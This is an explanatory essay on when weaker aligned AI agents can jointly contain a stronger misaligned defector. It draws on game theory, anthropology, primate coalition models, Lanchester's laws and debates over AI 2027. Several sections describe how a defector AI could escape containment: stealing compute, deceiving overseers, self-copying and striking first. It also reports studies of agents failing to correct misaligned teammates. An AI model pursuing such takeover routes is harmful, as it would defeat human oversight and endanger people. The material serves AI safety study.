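# When Aligned AI Agents Can Form a Stable Coalition Against a Stronger Defector

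## The containment problem and what alignment changes in it

In AI safety, the containment problem for groups of agents is the problem of determining when several weaker AI systems can jointly restrain a stronger one that no longer serves human purposes. An AI agent is software that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out with little supervision. It may write and run code, trade, negotiate or direct other agents. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the agent is aligned when it pursues the goals its principal legitimately intends. A defector is a misaligned agent that breaks the rules the others keep, and in the containment problem it is also the most capable single agent. Containment means stopping the defector from gaining resources or doing harm by restricting what it can reach, excluding it from dealings with others or shutting it down.

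Game theorists have long studied which alliances form and which fall apart, and anthropologists have described how weaker people join forces against a bully. Containing a stronger defector has become a practical problem because AI agents now work among other AI agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of advanced agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle, while developers still build and test AI systems in isolation. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes an everyday case in which users each have an assistant that negotiates meeting times, one assistant misbehaves, and a group of the others bands together to limit the damage. The workshop's participants thought this was most likely to work where one agent's gain need not be another's loss.

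### Four agents and a first calculation

Suppose three aligned agents, A, B and C, have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and a defector, D, has a power of 10. Power here is a single number for an agent's ability to prevail in a conflict. It combines computing resources, money, access to other systems, and skill at attack and defence. This is crude, but it makes the structure of the problem easier to see. A coalition is a set of agents that act jointly, and in the simplest version its power is the sum of its members' powers. A, B and C together have 12, which is enough to beat D, but the strongest pair, B and C, has only 9, so all three must take part.

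Whether the aligned agents try to contain the defector, D, depends on their payoffs. An agent's payoff is a number for how much it values an outcome, after subtracting any losses from taking part. Suppose containing D is worth 10 to each aligned agent, whether or not it helps, and joining the attempt lowers an agent's payoff by 2. Each member of a successful coalition then gets 8. An agent that joins a failed attempt gets −2, and one that stays out while D goes free gets 0.

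A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Two combinations qualify here if agents don't randomize. If all three join, each gets 8, and an agent that left would drop to 0 because the remaining two would be defeated. If nobody joins, each gets 0, and an agent that joined alone would lose 2. Inaction is therefore also stable, even though all three would prefer the full coalition.

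Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what each agent expects the others to do. Joining is worthwhile for an agent if it thinks the chance that both others will join is above one in five, because that chance times 10 must exceed the 2 it gives up by joining. The threshold is higher when failure brings larger losses. If D also takes 10 in retaliation from every member of a failed attempt, the threshold rises to three in five.

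### From foragers to machines

The idea that the weak can rule the strong by combining came into AI safety from anthropology. Christopher Boehm's *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic* restates a hypothesis that he first set out formally in 1993. Hunter-gatherers live in bands whose members treat one another as equals and tolerate neither bullies nor strong leaders. Boehm argued that they are as inclined to hierarchy as people in chiefdoms or states, and that their bands look equal only because the subordinates are firmly in control, not, as many scholars had thought, because they are equal by nature. He called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because "rather than being dominated, the rank and file itself manages to dominate" (1993 passage, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*). They do this by forming a single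 political coalition, which can criticise, ostracise, expel or even kill an offender.

According to Boehm, this requires an agreed standard of conduct and a way to find out who has broken it. Much of the bullying happens out of sight when a band splits up to forage, so victims have to report it and the others have to judge the report, which they do through gossip. The group also has to be nearly unanimous. If a bare majority moves against an offender and the offender's friends step in, the resulting factional fight does more damage than the original offence. Weapons help a great deal, since a spear thrown from a distance lets a weaker man threaten a stronger one.

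Every item on that list has a counterpart among AI agents, which explains the idea's appeal. The hypothesis met resistance at first, though Boehm reports that it is now widely accepted. Its main limitation for containment is that it describes groups with smaller differences in power. The strongest man in a band is weaker than several of the others together, and spears reduce his advantage further. D has twice the power of the strongest aligned agent, and AI agents may have no equivalent of the spear.

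### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) raised the idea of cooperative AI systems that jointly tame egoistic or misaligned ones. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) develops the proposal further. Most of the paper argues that competition among companies and among militaries will favour selfish AI agents over those that respect human interests. One remedy it proposes is an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AIs that band together to stop defectors from exploiting them. The name comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, for whom the Leviathan was a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force.

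Hendrycks argues that without any institution, many AI agents each pursuing its own goal would by default produce a free-for-all, and that choosing a good objective for each agent separately will not prevent this.

It then turns to humans, who escaped a similar predicament. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates as he pleases. Humans also like to dominate, but despotism is rarer and less stable among them than among many other social animals. Hendrycks, following Boehm, credits this to weapons and, above all, to the human habit of uniting against the most powerful individual.

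The next premise is that many AIs with different goals could cooperate to stop one AI from seizing too much control, just as people who disagree about a great deal can still cooperate to stop a would-be dictator. The argument depends mostly on this premise, but Hendrycks supports it only with the analogy to human politics and gives no model of when such a coalition would form or last.

The argument also assumes that ordinary law would not be enough, because laws matter little when nobody enforces them or when the enforcers break them. Incentives and regulation may keep a malicious AI from appearing, but Hendrycks considers a Leviathan the best protection against one that already exists. Developers should therefore build the infrastructure for transparent cooperation among AIs early. The internet's designers, for example, left out security, and decades of patches have not fixed the problem.

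Hendrycks acknowledges that a Leviathan works only if no single agent is stronger than the rest combined. Power often concentrates heavily at the top, as wealth does, and this would make a Leviathan less effective. In the running example, the others together exceed D by only 2, so if D's power rose from 10 to 13, no coalition of them could win. Hendrycks also notes that weapons may not equalize power if AI systems turn out to be robust and hard to destroy.

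The coalition's own members are another danger. Teaching AIs to cooperate would be catastrophic if they colluded against humans, so Hendrycks wants them to stay dependent on people, much as corals and the algae living inside them depend on each other. But humans have little to offer advanced AIs, so developers would have to impose the dependence artificially, and evolutionary pressure would work against it. The proposal therefore replaces the risk from one powerful agent with risks spread across a system. Hendrycks claims only that this is plausibly an improvement.

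Hendrycks's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, is even more guarded. It adds corruption, free-riding and inefficiency to the list of problems, and it borrows the idea of "bandwagoning" from international relations. States facing a rising power sometimes join it instead of balancing against it. Coup plotters may promise rewards to the first enemies to switch sides, and each enemy who switches worsens the odds for the rest, which gives them more reason to follow.

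The textbook also uses a payoff table from the psychologist Steven Pinker to show what a Leviathan does. Two parties each choose peace or aggression. If both choose peace, each gains 5. If only one attacks, the aggressor gains 10 and the other side loses 100. If both attack, each loses 50. (These figures omit the 100 that one of the textbook's two tables adds to peace for the profits of trade, which makes the comparison cleaner.) Aggression gives the higher payoff whatever the other side does, so war is the only equilibrium. If a Leviathan fines a successful aggressor 15 and each party to a war 200, peace becomes the better choice whatever the other side does.

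The result in that example depends entirely on the fines, which come from outside the game. The containment problem has no outside enforcer, so A, B and C must do the enforcing themselves, with their own resources, against a player stronger than any one of them.

### Why alignment enters at all

Hendrycks does not require the members of a Leviathan to be aligned. His proposal includes AIs "with differing objectives", and Peter Railton, the philosopher he cites for it, appeals to self-interest. In an interview with Katrien Devolder (2022), Railton said that other artificial agents would not want a single dominant one, because it would prevent them from achieving their own goals. He said they could therefore be humanity's allies in watching for such an agent, and might be better than humans at anticipating how it would operate. Railton compared this to protection against dictators, which ultimately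 depends on a population that notices the danger and can mobilise.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, applies the same idea to commerce. It argues that AI-run corporations that profit from trade would have their own incentive to thwart rogue AIs. Going rogue also becomes relatively less attractive as the existing order becomes more rewarding.

On this view, A, B and C only need goals that D would frustrate, whether or not they care about humanity. Such a motive is easy to find, but humans can't rely on it because it lasts only as long as D threatens the members. If D offered to leave A, B and C alone and take what it wanted from people, agents that care only about their own goals would have no reason to refuse, while aligned agents would have one because they care about the harm to people.

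Writers on the subject use "alignment" in at least three senses, and how much alignment helps depends on which one is meant.

In the strictest sense of alignment, all the agents share one objective. A, B and C rank every possible outcome in the same order, and none of them prefers an outcome because it does better there than the others do. Such agents can still fail to cooperate, which Hammond and colleagues call "miscoordination" when the agents have the same goal, but their goals don't conflict.

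In a second sense of alignment, each agent faithfully serves a different principal. This is closer to how companies sell AI agents, and it means that human disagreements can divide the agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. Suppose D does little harm to C's principal, so that containment is worth 1 to C and still 10 to A and B, and joining the coalition reduces an agent's payoff by 2. C serves its principal by staying out, which leaves A and B with a combined strength of 7 against D's 10. Since A and B would each gain 8 from successful containment, they could offer C some of that gain to join. The coalition may still form, but its members must now agree on C's compensation as well as a plan. Even a single principal can have conflicting aims. Hendrycks notes that in 2010 the US Department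 of Agriculture was campaigning for Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration urged them to eat less saturated fat.

Agents may also be only partly aligned, pursuing the intended goals in most situations but not all. This describes existing systems best. Suppose A, B and C each hold to those goals with probability 0.9 when the coalition needs them, and fail independently of one another. All three then hold with probability of about 0.73, so a coalition that needs every member is less reliable than any one of them. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because developers can copy a trained model at will, and three copies might all hold or all fail together. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failure among similar agents as a separate risk.

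### What a shared objective removes, and what it leaves

The strictest sense of alignment is the best case for containment. Showing exactly how it helps requires a weaker defector, so suppose D has a power of 6 instead of 10. Any two aligned agents can then contain D, since the weakest pair has a combined power of 7. The table gives a self-interested agent's payoff against each version of D.

| Others who join | D = 10: join | D = 10: stay out | D = 6: join | D = 6: stay out |
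|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| One | −2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Neither | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If the other two agents join, the third loses by staying out against a D of 10 but gains against a D of 6. It gets 10 rather than 8, because containment succeeds without its help and it avoids the cost of joining. Against the weaker D, all three joining is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but exactly two joining is, and so is nobody joining. Each agent would prefer to be the one that stays out, so each has a reason to wait for the others to commit. If the agents cannot talk and each joins with some fixed probability, there are two equilibria. In the better one, each agent joins about 89 per cent of the time, and D escapes in roughly one case in 28, although any two of its opponents could have stopped it.

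Suppose instead that the three agents share an objective, so each counts the sum of all three payoffs as its own. Containment is then worth 30 to each of them, minus 2 for every agent that joins. Against a D of 6, a coalition of two yields 26 and a coalition of three yields 24. Free-riding disappears because the agent that stays out counts the others' costs as its own and would be equally willing to take the place of either. Railton gave Devolder a milder example of the same effect. Automated fishing boats that value only their own catch will exhaust the fishery, as human crews do, while boats that give some weight to one another's goals can learn to fish sustainably.

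A shared objective also makes agents willing to join a coalition when they are less sure that the others will. Against a D of 10, a self-interested agent joins only if the chance that both others will join is above one in five. For an agent that counts 30 instead of 10, the threshold is one in fifteen. If each member of a failed attempt suffers retaliation of 10, a shared objective lowers the threshold from three in five to one in five, because each agent also counts the punishment the other two would suffer if it stayed away.

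But the agents still have to decide which of them will act. Any of the three possible pairs can beat a D of 6, and all three pairs are equally good. An agent that expects the other two to act will correctly conclude that joining them would waste 2. If all three reason this way at once, nobody acts. They could avoid this by all joining every time, which wastes a little, or by adopting a rule such as "the two strongest go". A rule works only if all three share it and apply it to the same facts. If their costs differ, they also need to know one another's costs to pick the pair with the lowest total.

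Timing raises the same difficulty in a more severe form. Against a D of 10, A and B must not move before C does, because together they have only 7. But they cannot wait indefinitely if D is growing. Suppose D starts at 6 and gains 1 a week. After one week, A and B together can no longer outmatch it. After three weeks, no pair can, so all three agents have to act. After six weeks, D has 12 and the whole coalition can at best match it. Agents with identical goals can therefore lose by taking too long to settle who moves and when. Even under a shared objective, nobody joining is still an equilibrium, because a lone agent that attacks D wastes 2 of the common stock.

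### Good goals and bad collective results

Hendrycks claims more broadly that even if every agent has a good goal, the group may produce something none of them wanted. In a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, for example, a community can become highly segregated although all its members want some diversity. Other examples are overfishing, recessions, and a seminar that people stop attending because each comes only if enough others do, so a few absences lead to more.

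Of these cases, the seminar is closest to that of A, B and C. Everyone would like it to flourish, but it fails because attendance depends on how many people are expected to attend, and so can settle at zero. This corresponds to the equilibrium in which nobody joins against D. The other cases involve agents with similar goals but no shared one. Each fisher who takes too many fish wants a larger catch for himself, and each of Schelling's residents cares about their own surroundings. When agents strictly share a single objective, the best outcome for the group is always an equilibrium, because nobody could gain by departing from it.

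Experiments with language models suggest that partly aligned agents behave less ethically in teams than alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks, set in a simulated consultancy that proposed business solutions and a simulated software team that built products. The teams met business goals better than the single agents but followed their ethical specifications less closely. The transcripts suggested two causes. Agents working on a narrow part of a problem dropped the ethical constraints that applied to the whole, and aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones.

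The failure to correct is the troubling part for containment, because these agents did not face a stronger defector. A team member only had to object, and often none did. However, the tasks were ordinary office work, and an agent that lets a dubious sales proposal pass might still react to an open grab for power. The result is evidence against assuming that aligned agents will police one another by default, but it does not show that they cannot.

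Social pressure can also directly change what the agents do. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examines populations built from nine language models, in which each agent's own leaning toward certain positions competes with a pull toward what the others are doing. Populations of individually aligned agents could settle into long-lasting misaligned states. There were also tipping points at which a few adversarial agents shifted the whole population, and the shift persisted after the manipulation stopped. If these results carry over to more consequential settings, D might be able to win over A, B and C without having to outfight them.

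How widely such findings apply depends again on what "aligned" means. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which reviews recent studies of this kind, notes that they use different notions of alignment and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they began to interact. In one study, an agent counts as aligned if it follows its own default position, which is very different from pursuing what its principal intends. The experiments are therefore evidence about partly aligned agents. For agents that truly share an objective, the evidence is still the arithmetic above, which predicts problems with coordination but not with motive.

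### The conditions a containing coalition must meet

Boehm's foragers, Hendrycks's caveats and the four-agent example lead to the same requirements. When D is 10, the coalition needs every member, so failing to meet even one requirement can leave the defector uncontained.

1. The members' combined power must exceed the defector's. Twelve beats 10 and loses to 13, and no amount of alignment alters that.
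2. No member that the coalition needs may do better by accepting an offer from the defector. If C cares only about its own payoff, it gets 8 from containing D and would take 9 to stay at home. A shared objective makes C much harder to buy, because C would count what A and B lose.
3. The coalition must hold together from within. B and C have 9 between them and A has 3, so once D is out of the way the two could turn on the third. Agents with one objective have no motive to, while agents with different principals might.
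4. The members must detect the defection and agree on who committed it. Good intentions are no help to an agent that cannot tell D from B.
5. Each member must know that the others are ready to act, and know that they know the same of it. Otherwise all three may wait, as they do in the equilibrium where nobody joins.
6. The threat to act must be credible, which means that the members would find it worth carrying out when the time comes or could not avoid carrying it out. An agent that weighs only consequences may decide, once the harm is done, that punishing D costs 2 and restores nothing.
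7. Enough members must be willing to bear the cost, even when each could leave the work to the rest. Self-interested agents fail here against a D of 6. Agents that share an objective are all willing, and still have to settle which of them will go.

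## When several weaker agents can outweigh a stronger one

Adding their strengths gives A, B and C a total of 12 against D's 10. Addition is only one rule for calculating combined strength, which measures what a coalition can bring to a conflict. It assumes that the larger total always wins and that agents neither gain nor lose strength by working together. Biologists and military theorists have used other rules. Under some of these, the coalition would win comfortably, while under others, fighting would be too risky to be worthwhile.

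### Three rules for combining strength

If the members' strengths simply add, the coalition has only a small margin over D. If poor coordination wastes a sixth of the coalition's strength, its total falls from 12 to 10, which only matches D's.

The ratio rule gives each side a chance of winning equal to its share of the total strength in the fight. *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* (Ihara, 2024) adds a synergy coefficient, s, which multiplies the coalition's total. When s is above 1, the members are stronger together than the sum of their individual strengths, and when it is below 1 they hinder one another. If A, B and C have a combined strength of 12 and D has 10, the coalition's chance of winning is 12s/(12s + 10), which is 55 per cent at s = 1 and 71 per cent at s = 2. This chance falls gradually as D gets stronger, so if D had a strength of 13, the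 three would still win 48 per cent of the time at s = 1.

The coalition can now lose, so whether its members should fight depends on the odds. If each gains b from a win and loses c from a defeat, fighting beats doing nothing when 1.2s is greater than c/b. In the first calculation, a member of a successful coalition got 8 and a member of a failed one lost 2, so c/b is 0.25 and even a clumsy coalition should fight. If D also takes 10 in retaliation from each loser, the loss is 12, c/b is 1.5, and the three should fight only if s is above 1.25. A shared objective doesn't change this, because it triples both the gain and the loss each agent counts. Agents that also count the harm D would do to people outside the coalition would accept worse odds.

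The third rule comes from the engineer Frederick Lanchester, who proposed two laws of combat in the 1910s. His linear law fits a series of duels, where a force's strength is the number of its units times the quality of each. His square law fits battles in which every unit can fire at every enemy. There the number is squared, because each extra unit both adds to the fire on the enemy and gives the enemy another target to spread its own fire over. If one side has M units of quality p and the other has N units of quality q, M falls at the rate qN and N falls at the rate pM. The quantity pM² − qN² then stays constant, so the side that starts with the larger term wins. So n units of quality 1 match a single opponent of quality n under the linear law, and a single opponent of quality n² under the square law.

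*Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) extends the square law to members of unequal ability by multiplying their average ability by the square of their number. A, B and C average 4, so their combined strength is 36 against D's 10. This is the same as the ratio rule with s equal to the number of members, which is a generous assumption about teamwork.

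| Rule | A, B and C against D | A and B against D |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12 to 10, certain win | 7 to 10, certain defeat |
| Ratio rule, s = 1 | 55% chance of winning | 41% |
| Ratio rule, s = 2 | 71% | 58% |
| Square law, with the ratio rule for the odds | 78% | 58% |

The coalition needs all its members to beat the defector if their strengths simply add. Under the square law, even the two weakest members together are favoured to win, so the coalition could survive the loss of any one member.

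Under the square law, a coalition that would win together can lose if its members fight one at a time. Suppose power is measured in identical units, and D has 10 while A, B and C have 3, 4 and 5. Together, the three have 12 units and beat D with about 6.6 left, the square root of 144 − 100. If D can fight A, then B, then C, its squared strength falls from 100 by 9, 16 and 25 to 50, so it wins with about seven units left. Under the linear law, it makes no difference whether they fight together or separately, and D runs out of units before it defeats C.

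### Feasible and profitable coalitions

A coalition that can win may still have no reason to form. *A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males* (van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel, 2004) distinguishes between feasible and profitable coalitions among male primates. A coalition is feasible if it is strong enough to beat its target. It is profitable if no member loses more than it gains and at least one member ends up better off. In the model, for example, males who attack a male ranked below them always win but never gain rank by it.

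The tests grew out of an earlier paper on levelling coalitions, in which lower-ranking males curb a dominant one without taking his place. *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males* (Pandit and van Schaik, 2003) assumes that each male's share of the matings is smaller than that of the male above him by a fixed fraction, b. This fraction measures despotism, meaning how far the top male can keep the matings to himself. The model defines a coalition's strength as the sum of its members' shares because it treats motivation as more important than small differences in fighting ability.

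When b is one half, the shares run 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the shares below the top add up to less than 1 however many there are. No levelling coalition is feasible at that level of despotism or above it. D's opponents can outweigh it only because their powers don't keep halving. If they did, C, B and A would have 5, 2.5 and 1.25, which makes 8.75, and a hundred still weaker recruits would not bring the total to D's 10. This threshold puts a number on Hendrycks's worry that power may concentrate too heavily at the top, because it shows how steeply power must fall from one agent to the next before adding weaker agents can no longer make up the difference.

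The burden of coordination narrows the range further. Pandit and van Schaik assume that this burden grows with the number of pairs in the coalition, which rises from three pairs among three members to 45 among ten. In a group of 11 males, the most common viable coalition has six members when coordination adds no burden, and fewer when it does.

There is some field evidence for the limit. Male baboons in East Africa form such coalitions, while those in southern Africa, where top males tend to monopolise paternity, do not. This supports the model but is a weak test of it, because the populations may differ in other ways and b is hard to estimate in the wild.

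One prediction makes the model harder to apply to containment. Where competition is moderately despotic, van Schaik and colleagues expect the coalitions that unseat a top male to consist of two or three males ranking just below him, who then move up. They expect large coalitions of middle- and low-ranking males only where the top male's advantage was already modest.

### Why the weak may side with the strong

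An agent that can tip a fight between two others may do better by joining the stronger. Ihara models this with three animals of unequal strength. Two, picked at random, come into conflict, and the third can help either one or stay out. Fights follow the ratio rule with synergy, and every loser suffers a penalty. The three models differ only in what happens to the prize. In Model 1 each winner gets the full prize, as when a victory raises the standing of both partners. In Model 2 the partners split a fixed prize equally. In Model 3 they split it in proportion to their strength.

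Only Model 3 can predict that the two weaker animals will combine against the strongest. In the other two models, a stronger partner improves the odds of winning without taking a larger share of the prize, so it is always the better choice. In Model 3, a stronger partner takes a larger share, so a weaker one can be the better choice. For the two weaker animals to combine, the synergy s must also exceed 1 + 2k, where k is what an animal loses in defeat divided by what it gains by winning.

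We can see the switch in the running example by applying Model 3 to the three agents other than A, with a prize of 10 and a penalty of 2 for losing.

| Choice | Expected payoff at s = 1 | Expected payoff at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C helps D against B | 2.21 | 2.71 |
| C helps B against D | 1.58 | 2.86 |
| B helps D against C | 1.58 | 2.12 |
| B helps C against D | 1.05 | 2.14 |

At s = 1, each of the weaker agents would rather help D against the other, but at s = 2 each slightly prefers to help the other against D. The only difference between the two columns is that the weaker agents work together better at s = 2; their goals are the same in both.

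Containment looks most like Model 1, because A, B and C all benefit when D is under control and nobody has to divide the benefit. Model 1 never predicts a coalition of the weak, but Ihara's animals don't care whom they beat, so a victory over B is worth as much to C as a victory over D. An aligned agent does care, because helping D against B makes the harm worse. Alignment therefore rules out joining D against B, the option that draws the weak to the strong in these models, and the agent only has to decide whether the odds against D are worth taking. Self-interested agents, of the kind Railton hoped might be humanity's allies, can still join D.

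The exact threshold is unreliable because small changes in the rules of the game can change which animals form a coalition. Ihara reviews three other models of three-way fights, and their predictions disagree. In one, each animal knows only its own strength, and only the two weakest ever pair off. In another, all three know everyone's strength and negotiate in turn, and any pair can form, depending on the strengths. In the third, Ihara's own earlier model, the attacker chooses its target and there is no penalty for losing, and any coalition that forms is the two weaker animals against the strongest.

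Sociologists studied the same problem in human groups. Theodore Caplow argued in 1956 that the relative strengths of three people predict which two will combine, and that the others often want the weakest as a partner. A year later, W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested the idea with students playing a board game. Each player's weight multiplied the dice roll, and any two players could pool their weights. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the most common alliance was between the two weaker players. Any pair would have won, so the weights gave nobody a real advantage, and the players apparently combined against the one who looked strongest. When the strongest player outweighed the other two together, most games had no alliance. People seem inclined to combine against the strongest player when they can win, though students who lost this game had no retaliation to fear.

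Primates are less consistent. Ihara collects 19 sets of observations of coalitions among males and sorts the coalitions by the ranks of those involved. Coalitions in which both partners ranked below their target were the most common type in only five of the 19 sets. Their share ranged from 3 per cent in one group of rhesus macaques (one coalition of 35) to 62 per cent in one community of chimpanzees (eight of 13), but both samples are small. In the largest set, 1,188 coalitions among bonnet macaques, it was 13 per cent. The share varies nearly as much within a single species, from 8 to 58 per cent among Barbary macaques.

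These figures count attempts by weaker primates to join forces against a stronger one, who was not always the top male. They don't measure how often the weaker side won. They show that such coalitions occur regularly among primates but are seldom the most common kind, and that their frequency doesn't depend on species alone.

### Alliances that appear abruptly

The models so far are about whether a given coalition should form. Gavrilets and colleagues instead simulate how alliances grow out of repeated quarrels among individuals that don't calculate the odds. Each individual has an affinity for every other, which determines how likely it is to join a quarrel on the other's side. The rest of the group notice a quarrel with some probability and may join in. Each side's strength follows the square law. Afterward, affinity rises between winners and falls between opponents, and all affinities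 fade with time.

In most runs with little interaction, no lasting alliance forms. A strong alliance appears quite suddenly as the group grows, or as its members notice more of its quarrels, intervene more readily or forget more slowly. Gavrilets and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, like water freezing. If newcomers also inherit the friendships of a parent or role model, a single alliance can include the whole group within a few generations, and its members then have similar success despite very different fighting abilities.

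Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, get a similar jump from different assumptions. In their model, a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths multiplied by a factor for how well the group can gossip. In a population of 15, one dominant individual rules while the factor is low, and no coalition smaller than the whole group ever does. When the factor reaches about 0.15, a coalition of all 15 begins to rule occasionally, and above about 0.35 it rules permanently.

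A factor of 0.15 means that the coalition wastes 85 per cent of its members' strength, and it can still win only because it has so many members. A, B and C need a factor above 0.83 to beat D, whereas fifteen agents of power 4 would need only 0.17. So a containing coalition can be small and well coordinated or large and rather poorly coordinated, and the second may be easier to arrange.

Free-riders raised the threshold only slightly in this model, from about 0.15 to 0.18. This is less evidence that coalitions can tolerate free-riding than it seems, because the simulation gave each possible coalition a random level of free-riding and the population could keep trying new combinations until it found one with almost none. The whole-group coalitions that won were always at least 95 per cent effective.

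If groups of AI agents behave in this way, a test with a few agents that seldom interact could show no sign of an alliance and be little help in predicting what a larger population with more frequent interactions would do. But nothing in the simulation by Gavrilets and colleagues directs alliances against the strongest individual, who may well be a member. Alliances form between individuals who win conflicts together, regardless of whom they beat. An alliance that includes everyone can also collapse soon after it forms, because any further conflicts are between its own members.

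Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that human equality later gave way to states because individuals could control weapons, food or information directly. In their account, the size of a coalition then mattered less, differences in individual power grew, and the square law stopped applying. D would operate in conditions much like these.

### Power that can copy itself

An ape is always one unit, but an AI agent can run as many copies of itself as its hardware allows. This undermines the main advantage that the square law gives to the weak. Suppose D divides its power of 10 among four copies of 2.5 each. Their average power times the square of their number is 40, against 36 for A, B and C, even though D has gained no computing power.

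The aligned agents can copy themselves too. Under the square law, a side's strength equals its total power times its number of units, so if both sides run the same number of copies, the comparison goes back to 12 against 10. The outcome then depends on each side's total hardware, money and access, and the weaker agents no longer gain an advantage from being more numerous. Adding up each side's power is therefore a reasonable rule for software agents, though for a different reason than with apes. It also means that D can grow stronger by taking over more hardware, whereas a dominant male ape can't acquire a second body.

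Copying may also make D better coordinated. Copies of one model start with the same goals and interpret instructions the same way, while A, B and C may come from different developers and answer to different principals. D's copies might therefore also have a high s, but the ratio rule as Ihara states it gives synergy only to the coalition. If D's strength is also multiplied, A, B and C lose their advantage once D's multiplier exceeds theirs by more than a fifth.

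Speed works partly like extra strength, since an agent that acts twice as often gets twice as much done. It also lets the faster side choose the order of events. If D can act before the others have agreed on anything, it can confront them one at a time. Under the square law, that was enough to reverse the result.

D needs even less if it strikes first. If strengths add, disabling A, the weakest member, leaves B and C with 9 against D's 10. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a similar worry about several groups of people who each control an AI that can improve itself. The more vicious groups may order an attack while the better ones still hope for peace, so even well-meaning groups have a reason to move early. In the running example, the advantage goes to whichever side is willing to strike first, and an aligned coalition will usually want evidence of wrongdoing before it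 attacks.

### Whether attack is easier than defence

D may have an attacker's advantage because it is willing to steal computing power, break into other systems, deceive the people who might stop it, and threaten pandemics or blackouts. Aligned agents that obey the law can do none of this, and they may need permission from several principals before they act. Defenders also have more to protect. If D can win by breaking through in any one of four areas, and the defenders have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding each, their chance of holding all four is only about two in three.

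Obeying the law also has advantages. A law-abiding agent can openly cooperate with governments, banks and network operators, which D has to deceive or rob. An agent that lies and steals also makes enemies once somebody notices. It's hard to say in general whether these advantages are enough, because the balance may differ between fields such as computer security and biology.

The most developed reply is *My response to AI 2027* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI wipes out humanity in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers in the story while everyone else's defences stay about where they were. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields in factories by 2030, the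 second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps.

He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut disease transmission fourfold, instant notice of infection threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, enough to stop any existing airborne disease. He expects computer security to favour the defender eventually too, because developers can run the best bug-finding AI on their code before they release it. Against manipulation, he wants each person to have an AI adviser only slightly weaker than the manipulator.

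Vitalik's goal is easier to meet than containment. He wants to "armor the sheep" more than to hunt the wolves, so the defenders don't have to shut D down. They have to make its attack likely enough to fail, even partly, that D would rather not try. Under the ratio rule with s = 1, D has a 45 per cent chance of beating A, B and C, so it should attack only if its loss from failing would be less than 83 per cent of its gain from winning. A coalition may therefore be able to deter D even if it is too weak to be confident of defeating it.

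He says his argument holds only if the leading AI does not already control local defences, cannot hack all of them at once, and does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend. He also concedes that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagree about how large a lead weaker agents can overcome. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a rival company with an aligned AI could prepare countermeasures against any particular attack. But he thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large, since the stronger AI could find a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the front. Even then, at least one would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment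 to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson replied in the same discussion that defenders could probably cope with a six-month lead, because an AI takeover and the physical infrastructure it needs would take years to roll out.

Kokotajlo and Davidson can disagree so sharply about a number of months because the effect of a lag depends on how fast power doubles. Suppose an AI's power doubles at a steady pace, and three equally strong followers face one leader. If the followers' power simply adds up, they outweigh the leader as long as each has more than a third of its power, which means a lag of less than about 1.6 doublings. If power doubles every four months, they can be six months behind and still outweigh it. If it doubles every month, a three-month lag leaves each with an eighth of the leader's power, and it would take more than eight of them to win. Kokotajlo is thinking of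 a period in which AI improves itself very quickly, while Davidson argues that factories and robots won't double that fast, whatever the software does. Both could be right about their own part of the problem, in which case the outcome depends on whether D needs the factories.

Kokotajlo points out a more basic problem that extra months would not solve. In *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone, so there is no aligned follower to build the defences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, asked in the same thread why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage. His example shows that a capable follower won't provide a useful defence unless somebody decides to use it to build one, though it doesn't show that defence is impossible.

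### How far behind the followers are

The best available measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through their developers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. If power tracked these scores and doubled every four months, three followers that far behind would have 5 units each, and their combined 15 would beat the leader's 10.

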